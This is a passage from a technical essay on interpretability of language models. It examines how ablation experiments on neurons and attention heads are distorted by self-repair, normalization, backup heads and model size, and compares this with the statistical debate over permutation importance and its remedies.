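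Mistral's loss in the 2024 experiment was worse than that of uniform guessing, but this does not settle whether the network was in an unnatural state either. The inserted values could have caused confident errors through the model's ordinary pathways. A version of the clamping test might help distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could record each later neuron's range on ordinary text, hold the neurons within those ranges during the ablated run, and measure how much of the rise in loss disappears. Because ordinary text is so varied, the ranges would be wide, and the test would probably miss more than it did on matched prompts.

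### When later layers hide the damage

A network can also reduce the damage from an ablation, as in the Hydra effect, where later layers compensate for an overwritten one. McGrath and colleagues found that this compensation was incomplete at every layer past the 13th of 32, so ablation still had some effect. But they warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so self-repair could distort a ranking of components as well as shrink the measured effects.

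Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour on general text. They resampled individual attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, using replacement activations from other training text. They compared how much each head adds directly to the correct token's score with how much that score drops when they overwrote the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.3.

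Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved after the ablation. In early layers, ablating a head often lowered the score by more than the head's direct contribution. Comparing early and late neurons by ablation damage could therefore be biased in favour of the early ones.

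Part of the repair requires no backup component at all. Before the final matrix, a normalization step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. If an ablation changes this factor to $S'$, and no later layer responds, the correct token's score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \times \text{score} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'} \times \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. For example, let the score be 15 and let the ablation remove a contribution of 0.5. If it also shrinks the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the formula gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the damage.

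How often the residual stream shrinks depends on the replacement rule. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the stream shrank in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Replacement text that gives neurons unusually large activations could enlarge the stream, which would scale down every other contribution and add to the damage. Rushing and Nanda did not test nonsense text.

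They estimate that normalization accounts for roughly 30% of the effect, but regard this figure as only a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues found at most 4.5% in their experiments on true and false statements. The two results may be compatible, because Ahmad and colleagues gave neurons their values from the opposite statement, and this swap doesn't necessarily shrink the stream.

Rushing and Nanda also traced repair to individual MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases studied. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

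Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. They changed a decisive neuron's activation in steps and measured how much 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed linearly, and 52 of those worked against the decisive neuron. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. On this account, the later neurons were already opposing the decisive neuron and oppose it less when its signal weakens, so no separate repair mechanism switches on.

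The later neurons' response followed a straight line only while the decisive neuron stayed between its values on the two statements. Beyond that range, the response levelled off. If the same is true elsewhere, an extreme replacement value would do more damage than the response at normal values would suggest, because the compensation would not increase in proportion.

Other evidence suggests that some components do stay dormant until something fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* examines the three heads mainly responsible for supplying the correct name when GPT-2 small completes a sentence. Removing all three lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

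A perfectly dormant backup looks like an irrelevant component while the main heads are in place. The paper's method therefore ablates each candidate with and without the main heads, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. This identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Neurons could have backups too, and resampling neurons one at a time would miss those backups whatever the replacement text.

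The amount of self-repair also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed heads that retrieve the name in the same kind of task and compared models at the point where the heads' lost contributions added up to 0.5. In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network made up for all of it. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained as damage. The smaller model has heads that normally hold back the predicted name, subtracting the equivalent of about 25% of its final lead, against about 5% in the larger model, so it could recover more when these heads eased off. If ablating a neuron does more damage in a large model than ablating a similar one does in a small model, the reason may be that the large model compensates less, rather than that the neuron is more important.

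### The same dispute in statistics

Statisticians have had a similar argument about the inputs to predictive models. To find out whether a model relies on a feature, they often shuffle that feature's values across the data and measure how much the predictions worsen. This method, called permutation importance, is resampling ablation applied to an input instead of a neuron.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) object that shuffling a feature creates impossible cases when features depend on each other. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status will produce pregnant men. The model has never seen such a case, so it has to extrapolate, and its errors there count toward the feature's importance.

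They demonstrated the problem using simulated data in which they knew how much each of ten features mattered. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and small neural networks ranked these two above three other features that mattered just as much, and often above one that mattered more. When all the features were independent, the same methods ranked them correctly.

A linear model ranked the features correctly in both cases because it extrapolates along the same straight line everywhere. Hooker and Mentch prove that a feature's average permutation importance in such a model is twice its squared weight times its variance. The same factor of two separates resampling from mean ablation for a neuron with a linear effect. Correlation therefore misleads the test only if the model also responds flexibly, as the later layers of a transformer do.

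Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional sampling or retraining. Conditional sampling draws a feature's new value from those that are plausible given the other features, which rules out impossible combinations such as pregnant men. Retraining means removing or shuffling the feature, training a new model and comparing the two models' errors, so that neither has to make predictions for impossible cases. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also reject unrestricted shuffling. Two of their three proposals, conditional model reliance and a version of knockoffs (synthetic copies of features that preserve their correlations), take the conditional approach.

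The analogy with neurons is close, because a neuron is an input to the layers after it. But Hooker and Mentch wanted to recover how the features affect the outcome in the data, and for that purpose a model's behaviour on impossible cases is an error. Interpretability researchers study the network itself, so its response to an impossible state is a fact about the network. That response is misleading only when a researcher uses it to explain how the network processes ordinary text.

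### What the remedies would mean for neurons

Both remedies lower the scores of correlated features, since another feature can supply much of the same information. The table shows the results of applying them to two neurons, each with a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, that have a correlation of 0.9. The model's output is the sum of the two neurons. Damage is the average squared error, as in the earlier linear examples.

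| Method | Damage from one neuron | Damage from both |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling from ordinary text | 2 | 7.6 |
| Best constant | 1 | 3.8 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 7.6 |
| Removing and retraining | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Conditional sampling and retraining both make each neuron in the pair look nearly unimportant, even though the two together produce the whole output. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing pairs of features and retraining, because scores for single features don't measure joint importance. The same advice applies to neurons, but testing every pair is difficult because a model with 100,000 neurons has about five billion of them.

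Sampling a neuron's new activation conditional on the rest of its layer would solve the mixing problem, but Li and Janson's objection applies, because the new activation would be nearly the same as the old one.

A practical version would have to condition on less. For instance, the experimenter could take the new activation from another text, at a position with the same current token and a similar distance from the start. The inserted value would then fit some of its surroundings but lose most of the information about the wider context. The experiment would therefore measure only how much the neuron matters beyond the information it carries about token and position. Random characters suit this approach poorly because they would contain no match for most tokens in ordinary text.

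A more ambitious version would need a model of which activations occur together. Liu and Chen mention that Luo and colleagues trained a generative model on a language model's activations and used it to move altered states back toward natural ones. But the planted pathways showed that an altered state can look natural where the experimenter intervenes and still activate a hidden pathway later.

To apply the retraining remedy, the experimenter would delete the neuron, train the network further and compare its loss with that of an intact network given the same extra training. The later layers would learn to work without the neuron, so its absence would no longer put the network in an unnatural state. But other neurons could learn to do its job, so the experiment would test whether a network needs the neuron rather than whether the original network used it. Testing every attention neuron in Mistral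 7B this way would take 131,072 separate training runs.

Optimal ablation can be seen as the smallest possible form of retraining. Fixing an attention neuron at one constant everywhere has the same effect as deleting it and adding a fixed vector to its head's output, so searching for the best constant retrains a single number. This takes far less compute than retraining the network and keeps the original weights. But because the later layers don't change, they may still receive combinations of activations that never occur on ordinary text.
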